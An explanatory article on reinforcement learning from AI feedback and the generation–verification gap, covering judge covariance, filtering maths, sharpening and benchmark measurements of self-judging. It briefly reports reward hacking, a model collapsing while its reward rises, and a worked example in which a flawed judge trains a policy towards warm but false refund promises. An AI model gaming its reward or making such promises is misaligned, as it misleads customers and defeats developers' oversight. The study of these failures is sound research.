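# The generation–verification gap: can a language model's feedback on its own outputs improve it beyond its priors?

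## What it means for a model's feedback to exceed its own priors

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on preferences or scores from a language model, whereas earlier methods used preferences or scores from people. For example, a model that answers email for an online shop might draft two replies to a rude message about a late parcel. One quotes the delivery terms and points out that the customer picked the slow option. The other apologizes, gives the parcel's location and explains how to claim back the postage. The developer asks the same model which draft is kinder. It picks the second, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make similar replies more likely. After thousands of such comparisons, the model writes kinder first drafts, although no person has read any of the drafts.

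It is not obvious what the model gained from this training, because it wrote both drafts and the only feedback it received was its own verdict. The policy is the model being trained, in its role of producing outputs. The judge is a model that evaluates outputs, and it is also called the labeler when its verdicts serve as training labels. The shop's model is both the policy and the judge.

### The steps of RLAIF

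*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced RLAIF as part of a method in which the judge applies a constitution, a written set of principles. Under one of these principles, the judge chooses the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) set out the procedure in detail and tested it at Google on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue. The PaLM 2 models used in that work are now outdated, but the steps are still worth knowing because later methods mostly replace one of them with a variant.

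The policy first produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, choosing words with some randomness. Without the randomness, both drafts to the rude customer would be identical and the judge would have nothing to choose between. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists variation among outputs as a condition for any self-improvement. Developers can also take pairs from elsewhere. For much of their work, Lee and colleagues used pairs from public datasets that people had already labeled, and replaced the human labels with the judge's.

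The judge then gets a prompt with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate outputs, and a closing cue such as "Preferred Response=". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the developer can read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. The order of the candidates affects the verdict, so Lee and colleagues asked each question twice, with the candidates swapped, and averaged the results. If the apologetic draft gets 0.8 in one position and 0.6 in the other, its label is 0.7 and the curt draft's is 0.3. Their smallest judge picked the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and their largest did so in 18%. They also tried having the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict, which generally brought the labels closer to people's.

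The developer then has to turn the verdicts into a training signal for the policy. The classic method is to train a reward model, a network that learns from preference labels to score any single output. Training adjusts the scores of the two drafts until the difference between them reproduces the label. For a label of 0.7 to 0.3, the apologetic draft should score about 0.85 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3. The reward model can then score replies that the judge never labeled. But its scores become less reliable as the policy changes during training, because the policy's outputs drift away from those the reward model learned from. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues tried dropping the reward model and having the judge score each new output from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a judge that puts half its probability on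 7 and half on 8 gives 7.5. A developer can also keep the verdicts as preference pairs and train the policy directly on those.

The policy writes new outputs, and the training algorithm uses a reward model or a direct score to raise the probability of those that score better than expected. Without safeguards, this tends to go wrong because any scorer has blind spots, and a policy optimized hard enough will find outputs that score well but read badly. This failure is known as reward hacking. Lee and colleagues noticed stray periods and spaces at the ends of their trained policies' summaries, suspected reward hacking, and removed the extra characters before showing the summaries to human raters.

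The standard protection is a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which captures how differently two models spread their probability over possible outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among outputs that the reward model can score accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. A coefficient, usually written β, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. Under the best policy for this trade-off, each output's probability is its probability under the starting policy multiplied by exp(reward/β), with the results rescaled to sum to 1. If the apologetic draft scores one point above the curt one, a β of 1 multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7, and a β of 0.5 by about 7.4.

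Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, inverts that formula. If the best policy is the starting policy reweighted by reward, then an output's reward can be inferred from how far its probability has moved from its starting value, so DPO needs no separate reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred output in a pair and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. The starting policy stays in the formula as the reference point, so the penalty still applies. Rafailov and colleagues had human labels in mind, but the calculation is the same whoever supplies the labels.

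### Stronger judges, equal judges and the same model twice

The word RLAIF covers at least three arrangements, and a success in one is often poor evidence about another.

In the first, the judge is stronger than the policy. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, the large version of PaLM 2 labeled outputs for a policy built on the extra-small version. Several open models got their preference training this way too. For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the preferred one. OLMo 3 used a mixture. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs. Another 125,000 had no judge, and the preferred reply was the one from a model with 32 billion parameters rather than the one from a model with 0.6 billion. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers'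 own report, the two kinds of pair brought different gains and worked best together.

Such results are little evidence of whether a model can teach itself, because the policy may only be learning to match a better model. Lee and colleagues themselves describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behavior into another.

Same-size feedback, in which the judge has as many parameters as the policy, removes that advantage. The two need not be the same checkpoint, or saved state of the weights. In the summarization version of this experiment, the judge was an instruction-tuned extra-small PaLM 2, and the policy was an extra-small PaLM 2 fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. Lee and colleagues said that this was not strict self-improvement. Two models of the same size can be trained differently, and the judge may have abilities that the policy's fine-tuning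 weakened or never taught.

Strict self-feedback closes that gap as well by using the same checkpoint as the judge and the initial policy. Lee and colleagues tested this on helpful dialogue, with the starting model scoring replies from 1 to 10. The policy changes during training while the judge stays frozen, so the two differ from the second update onwards, but everything the judge contributes was already in the initial policy's weights.

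Only same-size and strict self-feedback test the claim that a model's feedback can improve it beyond its own priors. Song and colleagues explain that developers care about these two kinds of feedback because human labels are expensive and a developer whose model is already at the frontier has no stronger model to use as a judge.

Real pipelines can be hard to classify as strict self-feedback. Bai and colleagues used a separate pretrained model to judge harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's constitution to produce training data for future versions, including "rankings of possible responses", so the labeler and the model being trained can belong to different generations. Moonshot AI says its Kimi K2 model "acts as its own critic" on tasks without checkable answers, but the same system also learns from tasks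 with checkable answers, which bring in outside information.

### Two things "priors" can mean

A model's prior is, loosely, whatever it brings to the new training. For a labeler, the prior covers two things, and an argument that holds for one can fail for the other. The first is its default outputs, which are what the policy produces before the feedback training, such as the curt draft about delivery terms. The second is the judge's standards, which are the knowledge, preferences and biases that show in its verdicts, including whatever makes it rate an apology as kind.

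In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) separates generation from judgment in a mathematical model of RLAIF. One direction in the network's internal representations governs what it tends to generate, and the constitution activates a different direction when the network judges. Young writes that "knowing and doing are decoupled." Young assumes this separation, so the mathematics makes the distinction precise but doesn't show that real networks are built this way.

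Some evidence that they can come apart is almost comically mundane. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. Told to name a running shoe brand, they mostly answered Nike; asked to recommend one, Brooks. In 26 of the 42 categories the brand that most models finally picked as a recommendation differed from the brand they named. Parikh then followed three open training pipelines stage by stage, reading off the probability of each brand from a short list. At the DPO stage the recommended brand gained 11 to 24 percentage points on the named one, although the preference data hardly mentions brands. (In the smaller OLMo 3 model, freely sampled answers shifted only at the later reinforcement learning stage.)

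Parikh suspects that the new brand preferences came from the judges. In Tulu 3, whose pairs GPT-4o rated, DPO moved the policy's picks about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o itself recommends, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. The evidence is thin because it comes from one pipeline, and Parikh queried a later release of GPT-4o than the one that did the labeling. The judge was also an outside model, so the result has no bearing on self-feedback as such. Still, it shows the second kind of prior, because the policy moved away from its default outputs and towards its judge's preferences on questions that the labels barely covered. Recommending a brand such as Brooks is a matter of preference, so this shift didn't make the policy's answers more correct.

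So the claim can mean two things. If a model's priors are its default outputs, the claim is that training on verdicts from a judge no stronger than the policy improves the policy's outputs. If they are the judge's standards, the claim is that the trained policy can be right where the judge is wrong.

The shop example shows how the answer to the first question can be yes while the answer to the second is no. Suppose the judge rates every apology as kind, including apologies that promise refunds the shop will not pay. Training moves the policy from curt replies to warm ones, which most customers would count as a gain. But it also moves the policy towards false promises, which become more frequent with further comparisons because the judge rates these replies as kind too. Lee and colleagues warned that a labeler's biases can pass into the preferences and grow in the trained policy. For medicine,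 law and employment, they recommended keeping trained human experts as the gold standard.

The first form looks plausible because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. Asking the model to judge its own answer may draw out information that its default outputs leave unused. This could explain how the model can write the curt draft and then tell that it was unkind, even though no outside information enters the loop.

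*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the simple example of a model that may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it answers "What is the capital of France?" When Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught invented facts to eight open models, the models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could state it. This asymmetry is usually called the generation–verification gap. For training, the relevant definition is the rise in average quality when a policy's outputs are reweighted or filtered using a judge's verdicts.

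Davidson and colleagues also warn that the term "generation–verification gap" covers different kinds of gap. Besides factual gaps, there are computational ones, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, and aesthetic ones, where people can recognize the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it. Choosing the kinder of two emails is closest to the aesthetic kind, which has no answer key, so evidence from capitals and invented facts applies to it only by analogy. The gap may be missing even where answers can be checked. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* cites work suggesting that models are often no better at telling their own good answers from their bad ones than at writing a good answer.

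## Calculating what a judge can add to a model's own outputs

According to *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, RLAIF in which the model is its own judge relies on good answers being easier to verify than to generate. A short calculation gives a more exact condition for how good the judge has to be. A judge can help even if it is wrong about most of the outputs it evaluates, but only its verdicts on the policy's own outputs matter.

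### The gap and the relative gap

Song and colleagues give each output a quality score u, which on a math problem is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy's performance is its average u over all prompts and all the outputs it might produce. The judge also scores each output, and a function w turns the judge's score into a nonnegative weight. Reweighting multiplies each output's probability by its weight, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1 for each prompt. The generation–verification gap is the average quality of the reweighted outputs minus that of the original ones.

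Different choices of w correspond to different training methods. If a developer keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold, w is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, w is exp(score/β).

The gap is computed without training the model. If the model is then trained to imitate the reweighted outputs, it improves by at least the gap minus the imitation error. Song and colleagues prefer the gap to comparing the model before and after training, because training has side effects. Two of their models improved by more than the gap in the first round because they also learned the answer format that the benchmark required.

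A policy that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however good its judge. The relative gap corrects for this. For each prompt, Song and colleagues divide the gain by the distance between the policy's current average and the best possible score, and then average over prompts. Dividing before averaging gives more weight to gains on prompts where the policy was already strong. If a policy gains five points on a prompt where it was right 90% of the time and five on a prompt where it was right 10% of the time, its relative gains are 50% and about 6%. These average to 28%, although the policy has closed only a tenth of its total shortfall. The relative gap can even differ in sign from the unscaled gap, as it did for one small model on sudoku puzzles.

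### The judge's verdicts must vary with quality

Take a single prompt and let E stand for an average over the policy's outputs to it. Reweighting multiplies the probability of each output by w/E[w], so average quality becomes E[wu]/E[w]. Subtracting the original average gives the gain:

E[wu]/E[w] − E[u] = (E[wu] − E[w]E[u]) / E[w] = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

The covariance, Cov(w, u), is positive when outputs with above-average weight tend to have above-average quality. The gap is the average of this expression over prompts.

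Because the averages are taken over the policy's own outputs, a judge can be skilled in ways that add nothing. The online shop's model may be excellent at telling polite emails from abusive ones, but if it never writes abusive emails, that skill has no effect on the covariance. To add anything, the judge must be able to rank the drafts the model does write, which differ in whether they apologize, locate the parcel or promise a refund.

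The judge's scores also have to distinguish right from wrong outputs to the same prompt. A judge might give every answer to a question the same score, high for easy questions and low for hard ones. Its scores would correlate with correctness over a whole dataset, but the weights within each prompt would be equal, so the gain would be zero. Filtering the whole dataset with one threshold would still raise the share of right answers in the training data, mostly by removing the hard questions.

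Young's theorem about values has the same form. When the KL penalty is strong, exp(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β, so the gain is close to Cov(score, u)/β. In Young's model, u is how well an output accords with true values, and to a first approximation training helps exactly when this covariance is positive. A judge with a fairly poor sense of values therefore still helps if it tends to prefer the model's better outputs. Young's abstract suggests a more demanding condition, that the judge's sense of values should be better than the one implicit in the model's default outputs, but the theorem doesn't require this.

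### Filtering answers and choosing between pairs

Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 24 wrong, so 57% of the kept answers are right and the gap is 17 points. If every prompt has these rates, the relative gap is 29%, since the policy had 60 points left to gain. A judge that accepts 80% of both kinds keeps 32 right answers and 48 wrong ones, which leaves accuracy at 40%.

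If p is the policy's accuracy and the judge accepts a fraction a of right answers and b of wrong ones, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by p(1−p)(a−b) / (pa + (1−p)b). The judge's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to this gain. When p is 40%, a judge that accepts every right answer and 90% of the wrong ones makes 54 mistakes per 100 answers, but 43% of the answers it keeps are right. A judge that rejects 95% of answers at random makes only 41 mistakes on average but doesn't improve accuracy.

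A filter multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, which was 2 in the first example. A stricter judge that accepts 8% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones therefore also yields a set of accepted answers that is 57% right, but the developer has to sample ten times as many answers to get the same amount of training data.

Reinforcement learning depends on the judge in a slightly different way. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of outputs to one prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. In their model, accuracy rises if a is greater than b, stays the same if they are equal and falls if b is greater. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems. A checker ran each program against test cases, and they randomly flipped its verdicts at rates they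 chose.

| Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training, so training with the checker that had equal acceptance rates made almost no difference. In the last row, the checker accepted wrong programs ten percentage points more often than right ones, and the model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems. The third and fourth rows have the same difference between a and b, but the checker that never accepted a wrong program gave slightly better results. The difference between those two checkers would be far larger if they were used as filters, because the one that never accepted a wrong program would keep only right ones.

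A judge with a negative covariance still holds usable information, because the developer could reverse its verdicts. Song and colleagues point out that a small set of outputs with known quality is enough to set the sign and strength of the weights. But those quality labels have to come from outside the loop.

Many RLAIF pipelines use comparisons instead of filters. If the policy draws two independent answers, both are right with probability p², and exactly one is right with probability 2p(1−p). Let q be the probability that the judge picks the right answer from such a mixed pair. The chosen answer is then right with probability p² + 2p(1−p)q, which is an improvement over p of

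(2q − 1) p(1 − p)

When p is 40% and q is 70%, choosing once between two answers adds 9.6 percentage points to accuracy. A perfect judge would add 24 points, and choosing at random would add none. The factor p(1−p) is largest when the policy is right half the time, and it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. If only 5% of answers are right, even a perfect judge adds less than five points, because most pairs contain two wrong answers.

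Pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to the gain, but the judge still labels them and the policy trains on those labels. The policy learns the judge's other preferences from them, such as a preference for a particular length, tone or brand.

The pairwise calculation also works for emails, whose quality varies by degrees. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the better of two random drafts beats the average draft by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. If a judge's scores also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ with quality, the gain from using its pick is only ρ times as large. With σ of 10 points and ρ of 0.6, the gain drops from 5.6 points to 3.4. Young's simplified network has a ceiling of the same form, in which ρ measures how well its internal representations capture true values. Its gain therefore falls short of a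 perfect judge's by at least (1−ρ)σ/√π, whatever principles the developer writes into the constitution.

### Better answers without new information

One objection to strict self-feedback comes from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that nothing computed from a model's weights can hold more information about the world than the weights do, and this includes both the model's verdicts and the policy trained on those verdicts. Young asks why the model would write a harmful reply if it had the information to recognize the harm, and how its verdict could help if it lacked that information.

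The inequality still leaves room for improvement because it measures information, not the work needed to use it. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, so telling someone that they are 89 and 97 adds no information in the technical sense. But it spares them a search, and they can check the answer with one multiplication. Likewise, a model's weights can determine that one answer is better than another even when the model fails to find the better one in a single pass of writing.

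A policy can also become more accurate just by using its own probabilities differently. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If the developer draws many samples and takes the most common answer, the result is almost always right, because the right answer was already the most likely one. Training on that result can make the policy give it at the first attempt.

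The inequality does set a limit. If the shop changed its refund rules last week and neither the weights nor the prompt contain the change, the model can't learn it from any number of comparisons. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions. They expect that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and that checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

In practice, the loop usually takes in information from outside the model. People choose the prompts and write the judge's instructions, and both carry information about what the developer wants. A developer who uses a few labeled examples to decide when to stop training adds more information.

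### Sharpening and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed the idea of unused knowledge into a theory they call sharpening. The model gives each of its outputs a self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. Sharpening is any process that shifts the model's probability towards the outputs with the highest self-reward. The score could be a judge's verdict, but for their theorems Huang and colleagues use the simplest option, the probability the model assigns to the whole output.

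A language model needs training to produce its own most probable output because it writes one word at a time. Suppose the shop's model opens a reply with "Thanks" with probability 0.6 and with "Sorry" with probability 0.4. After "Thanks" it is equally likely to continue in two ways, and after "Sorry" it always continues in the same way. The most probable complete reply is the one beginning with "Sorry", at 0.4, against 0.3 for each of the others. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at every step, starts with "Thanks" and so misses that reply. For long outputs, finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method solves every instance efficiently, but computing the probability of an output that is already written is easy.

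Huang and colleagues study two ways to sharpen. In the first, the policy generates N outputs for each prompt, the developer keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and the policy trains on the kept outputs. The second is reinforcement learning on the self-reward with a KL penalty, which in the ideal case raises each output's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the email example, a β of 0.5 cubes the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the "Sorry" reply ends up with 54%. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds an output that holds more than half of the probability, so it will find the "Sorry" reply. The trained model needs only one attempt because the search was done during training.

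Both methods need the initial policy to sometimes produce the good output, a requirement called coverage. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient: for each prompt, they divide one by the initial policy's probability of the best output, then average over prompts. A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the best output has a probability of 1 in 100, then 100 samples contain it 63% of the time and 300 samples 95% of the time. If the probability is 1 in a million, 300 samples will almost certainly miss it, and even a perfect judge can't select an output that isn't there. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If the best output has a probability of one half on 99 prompts and 1 in 10,000 on the hundredth, the coefficient is about 102.

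Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Rad and colleagues derive the extreme case of this limit from their own equations, in which a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Language models give nearly every string of words some tiny probability, so their practical limit is the number of samples a developer can generate.

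Reinforcement learning is an exception because it can sample from the policy as it changes and add a bonus for unfamiliar outputs. If the outputs share enough structure that scores on some predict scores on others, the policy can learn to produce outputs that it almost never produced at the start. Huang and colleagues prove this for a simple class of models in which selection from the initial policy would need exponentially many samples. They call the example "quite stylized", and the proof doesn't establish that large language models have the structure it requires.

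Huang and colleagues tested small models from 2023 and 2024 on math, science and logic questions. Coverage was not the main obstacle, since the models produced a right answer at least once in 50 attempts on most questions. Picking the most probable of the 50 beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding for only some. They then trained on the selected outputs in four combinations that had looked promising, and accuracy rose by 2% to 19% relative to greedy decoding. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint in each training run.

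The theory guarantees a higher self-reward, but not higher quality. The most probable of the 50 outputs was sometimes a worse one, either because the model was weak at the task or because short answers have higher probabilities and leave out useful reasoning. For the shop, the most probable reply might well be the curt one. Sharpening by probability would then make the model more reliably curt, so the developer needs a judge that scores kindness.

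### Random errors average out and systematic errors don't

Two judges with the same accuracy can have very different effects. Suppose the first has a 60% chance of being right on any pair, independently on each attempt. Its majority verdict over 101 attempts at the same pair is right about 98% of the time. The second judge is always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the other 40%, so its majority verdict over 101 attempts is still right on only 60% of pairs.

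Training on many labels has a similar averaging effect. Independent mistakes push the policy in conflicting directions and mostly cancel, while the judge's real preferences add up. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, such noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. Their noisy runs were still behind the clean one after 1,410 steps, which supports the claim about speed but doesn't test whether the runs end in the same place. They also flipped the verdicts at random, so the checker was equally likely to accept any wrong program, whereas a language model judge is more likely to accept some kinds of wrong answer than others.

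A small extension of the filter example shows the consequences. Suppose 40% of the shop's draft replies are good and 50% are ordinary failures, with faults such as curtness. The other 10% are persuasive failures, which warmly promise refunds that the shop will not pay. The judge accepts 80% of the good replies, 20% of the ordinary failures and 95% of the persuasive ones. After each round, the policy learns to reproduce exactly the mix of replies that the judge accepted, and the same judge filters the new replies.

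| Rounds of filtering | Good | Ordinary faults | Persuasive faults | Share of faulty replies the judge would accept next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 62% | 19% | 18% | 57% |
| 2 | 70% | 5% | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 70% | 1% | 29% | 92% |
| 6 | 59% | under 1% | 41% | 95% |
| 9 | 46% | under 1% | 54% | 95% |

The first two rounds improve the policy, because many of its replies are curt and the judge is good at removing those. After that, most of the remaining faulty replies are refund promises, and the judge accepts 81% of faulty replies and 80% of good ones. The covariance is therefore slightly negative, even though the judge hasn't changed. From the third round onwards filtering does harm, and by the eleventh the policy writes fewer good replies than it did at the start. Measuring the gap before training would not have predicted this, since that measurement describes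 the initial policy's outputs.

The share of all replies that the judge accepts rises every round, from 52% in the first to 87% in the ninth. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* describes a feedback loop in which better models get more of their outputs accepted and so have more data for the next round. With a flawed judge, the acceptance rate can also rise while the policy gets worse.

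Measuring progress by a model's own confidence has the same weakness. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, assume that the gap drives improvement and shrinks as the policy catches up with the judge, so that gains shrink exponentially and quality approaches a limit. But in their derivation, quality means the probability that the model gives to its answers, so a policy that became more certain of its refund promises would count as improving.

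A real training run has shown a rise and fall similar to the table's. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a math model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. On one large problem set, the model's accuracy rose for several hundred training steps, then collapsed while the reward rose sharply.

In the calculation, filtering n times with the same judge is equivalent to reweighting the initial outputs once by w to the power n. For weights of the form exp(score/β), this is the same as dividing β by n. A strong KL penalty to the original policy therefore acts like stopping after fewer rounds. It limits both the harm from the judge's mistakes and the gain from its good verdicts. Without such a limit, probability concentrates on the outputs that the judge accepts most often among those the policy can produce. Selection can move a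 policy well past its default outputs, as the first two rounds do, but it moves the policy towards what the judge prefers, and in this example the judge rates a false promise above an honest apology.

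## Measuring whether a model judges better than it generates

Measuring the generation–verification gap requires an answer key to score the outputs against, which exists for math problems but not for qualities like kindness. Song and colleagues used math problems to measure the gap in 21 open models from 2023 and 2024, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Anyone who can sample from a model and read its word probabilities can repeat the test.

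### Running the test

The main benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Song and colleagues took about 1,320 of these problems and had each model write 128 solutions to each, with some randomness in word choice. The same model then judged every solution once, without access to the answer key. The researchers dropped the solutions that scored below a threshold and compared the accuracy of the remaining solutions with that of the full set.

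Suppose 64 of the 128 solutions to one problem are correct, and 17 of the 26 solutions the judge scores highest are correct. Keeping only those 26 raises accuracy on that problem from 50% to 65%. The gap is the average of these changes over all problems. Measuring it for one model takes about 169,000 solutions, and as many verdicts for each judging format, which is far less work than a training run.

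To test whether one verdict per solution is enough, Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge each solution 64 times. The bigger models gave nearly the same verdict every time on most solutions. One verdict is therefore an adequate measurement for these models, but their consistency also suggests that most of their mistakes are systematic, so a majority vote over repeated verdicts would not remove them.

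All the main results come from base models, which have had no instruction tuning or preference training. Song and colleagues wanted to exclude the effects of such training, partly because the tuned version of Llama 3.1 had already gone through a form of self-improvement. But most developers who use self-feedback start from a tuned model, and these results may not apply to it.

A repeat of the test would be more reliable if the developer chose the threshold on a separate set of problems and sampled with the same randomness as in the planned training. Song and colleagues reported gaps at the thresholds that worked best on the benchmark itself, which slightly overstates how well the model judges. When they sampled less randomly, the gains shrank, probably because the solutions differed less from one another.

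### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In the simplest judging format, the judge sees the problem and one solution and answers "Correct" or "Incorrect". The score is the rescaled probability of "Correct", so the judge can't write out any reasoning first. In the reasoned formats, the judge writes a justification of up to 50 words, then gives either a score from 1 to 10 or a plain verdict. In a tournament, the judge picks the better of two solutions and the winners advance to the next round, so five rounds reduce 32 solutions to one.

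Whether the gap is positive can depend on the format. The table shows GSM8K results for three models from one family, with gaps in percentage points.

| | Qwen-1.5 7B | Qwen-1.5 14B | Qwen-1.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 53.2% | 63.9% | 74.6% |
| Probability of "Correct", top fifth kept | +7.4 | −5.6 | +4.8 |
| Reasoned verdict | +4.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Reasoned score, threshold of 8 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +2.5 |
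| Tournament, five rounds | +3.6 | +3.2 | +6.4 |

Scoring answers by the probability of "Correct" gave the 7B model its largest gain but made the 14B model noticeably worse. Formats that let the judge reason often produced smaller gains, but their gaps were positive for every medium-sized and large model that Song and colleagues tested. A developer who can't measure the gap first would do better to let the judge reason.

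In some formats, a stricter threshold helps only up to a point. When Song and colleagues filtered by the probability of "Correct", the gap rose and then fell as they tightened the threshold. Extra tournament rounds also tended to add less each time, because the wrong solutions that remain are ones the judge has already preferred. With reasoned scores, the gap kept growing as the threshold rose. The most common score was 10 out of 10 for every model whose scores they plotted, so a lenient threshold removes very little. The best threshold was similar for most models on the same task, so a developer can tune it on a small model and apply it to a large one. Song and colleagues don't expect it to carry over to a different task.

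Judging formats can also be combined by keeping only the solutions that pass every filter. For Qwen-2 1.5B, filtering by the probability of "Correct" gave a gap of 5.3 points, filtering by the reasoned score gave 2.8, and using both gave 7.7. The same model produces both verdicts, but they correlate only weakly, so each filter catches errors that the other misses. If one filter is harmful, however, the combination will still be harmful. For Qwen-1.5 14B, adding the reasoned score to the probability filter only moved the gap from −6.1 to −5.7, so it makes sense to test each filter alone before combining them.

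### Math, trivia and sudoku

With reasoned scores on GSM8K, the relative gap tended to rise with pretraining compute. In the Qwen-2 family it was 1.6% for the 0.5B model, 10.0% for 1.5B, 13.7% for 7B and 14.3% for 72B. The unscaled gap showed no such trend, at 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points. The 72B model already solves 82% of the problems, so even a good judge has few errors to remove.

Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. I would treat this as a rough tendency.

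The Qwen-1.5 7B model had a smaller relative gap than the 4B model, and most families had only two to four models. Song and colleagues also did not find the trend in two of the three instruction-tuned families they checked.

They conclude that self-improvement doesn't work for the smallest models, but this depends on the format. In the reasoned formats, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B all had gaps below one point. But filtering by the probability of "Correct" and keeping the top fifth gave Qwen-2 0.5B a gap of 3.4 points and Llama-2 7B a gap of 2.2. These models' word probabilities may contain some information about correctness even if the models are too weak to write a useful justification.

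The near-zero result on trivia mentioned earlier comes from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. Song and colleagues used 3,610 of them. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, so it had plenty of room to improve, but filtering added only 0.3 points. No model of any size gained a full point. The published results cover only the probability of "Correct", so they don't show whether a judge that reasons would do better.

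Sudoku should be an ideal case for self-feedback, because solving large grids is NP-hard while the time to check a filled grid grows only modestly with its size. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 puzzles with 4-by-4 grids, letting them reason both when solving and when checking. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers using its own checks raised this by 17 points to about 26%. A judge that accepted correct grids about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones on every puzzle would produce the same gain. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2. The other models, including Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B, gained less than a point or lost accuracy.

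Qwen-2 7B solved 2% of the puzzles and had a gap of almost exactly zero. A judge that accepted 80% of right grids and 10% of wrong ones would have raised accuracy from 2% to 14% among the grids it accepted. The model's verdicts therefore carried almost no information about whether a grid was right, although a short computer program can check one perfectly.

Complexity theory describes how the work of the best algorithm grows with the size of the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will carry out the algorithm without errors. The worked example that Song and colleagues wrote for the sudoku judge has 19 checks, covering the puzzle's given digits and every row, column and quadrant. A judge that gets each check right 95% of the time, independently, will get all 19 right only 38% of the time. Song and colleagues suspect that familiarity matters too, since pretraining data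 probably contains many examples of people checking math and few of people checking sudoku, but they proposed this after seeing the results and didn't test it.

### Judges of a different size or family

In strict self-feedback, a larger model is both a better judge and a better policy, and a better policy's mistakes are harder to spot. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by pairing models of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. With the other model held fixed, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the policy. A small judge costs less to run, but it did not always produce a positive gap on a larger policy's outputs.

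The rising relative gap on GSM8K suggests that the judge improves faster than its job gets harder, at least for base models on math. Later work gives reason to doubt that this continues. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models gained little from verifying their own solutions on any of the tasks tested. Models often favored solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and post-training for reasoning could strengthen this bias. Stronger models were less useful for judging their own work but more useful for judging the work of models from other families.

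*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also found that the quality of self-verification did not vary consistently with parameter count. A 7B Qwen model did better than a 1.5B one, but an 8B DeepSeek model differed in reliability from the 7B Qwen model despite being a similar size. A developer who wants feedback from a model the same size as the policy may therefore get more from a judge of another family than from a second copy of the policy.

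### Studies that found no reliable advantage

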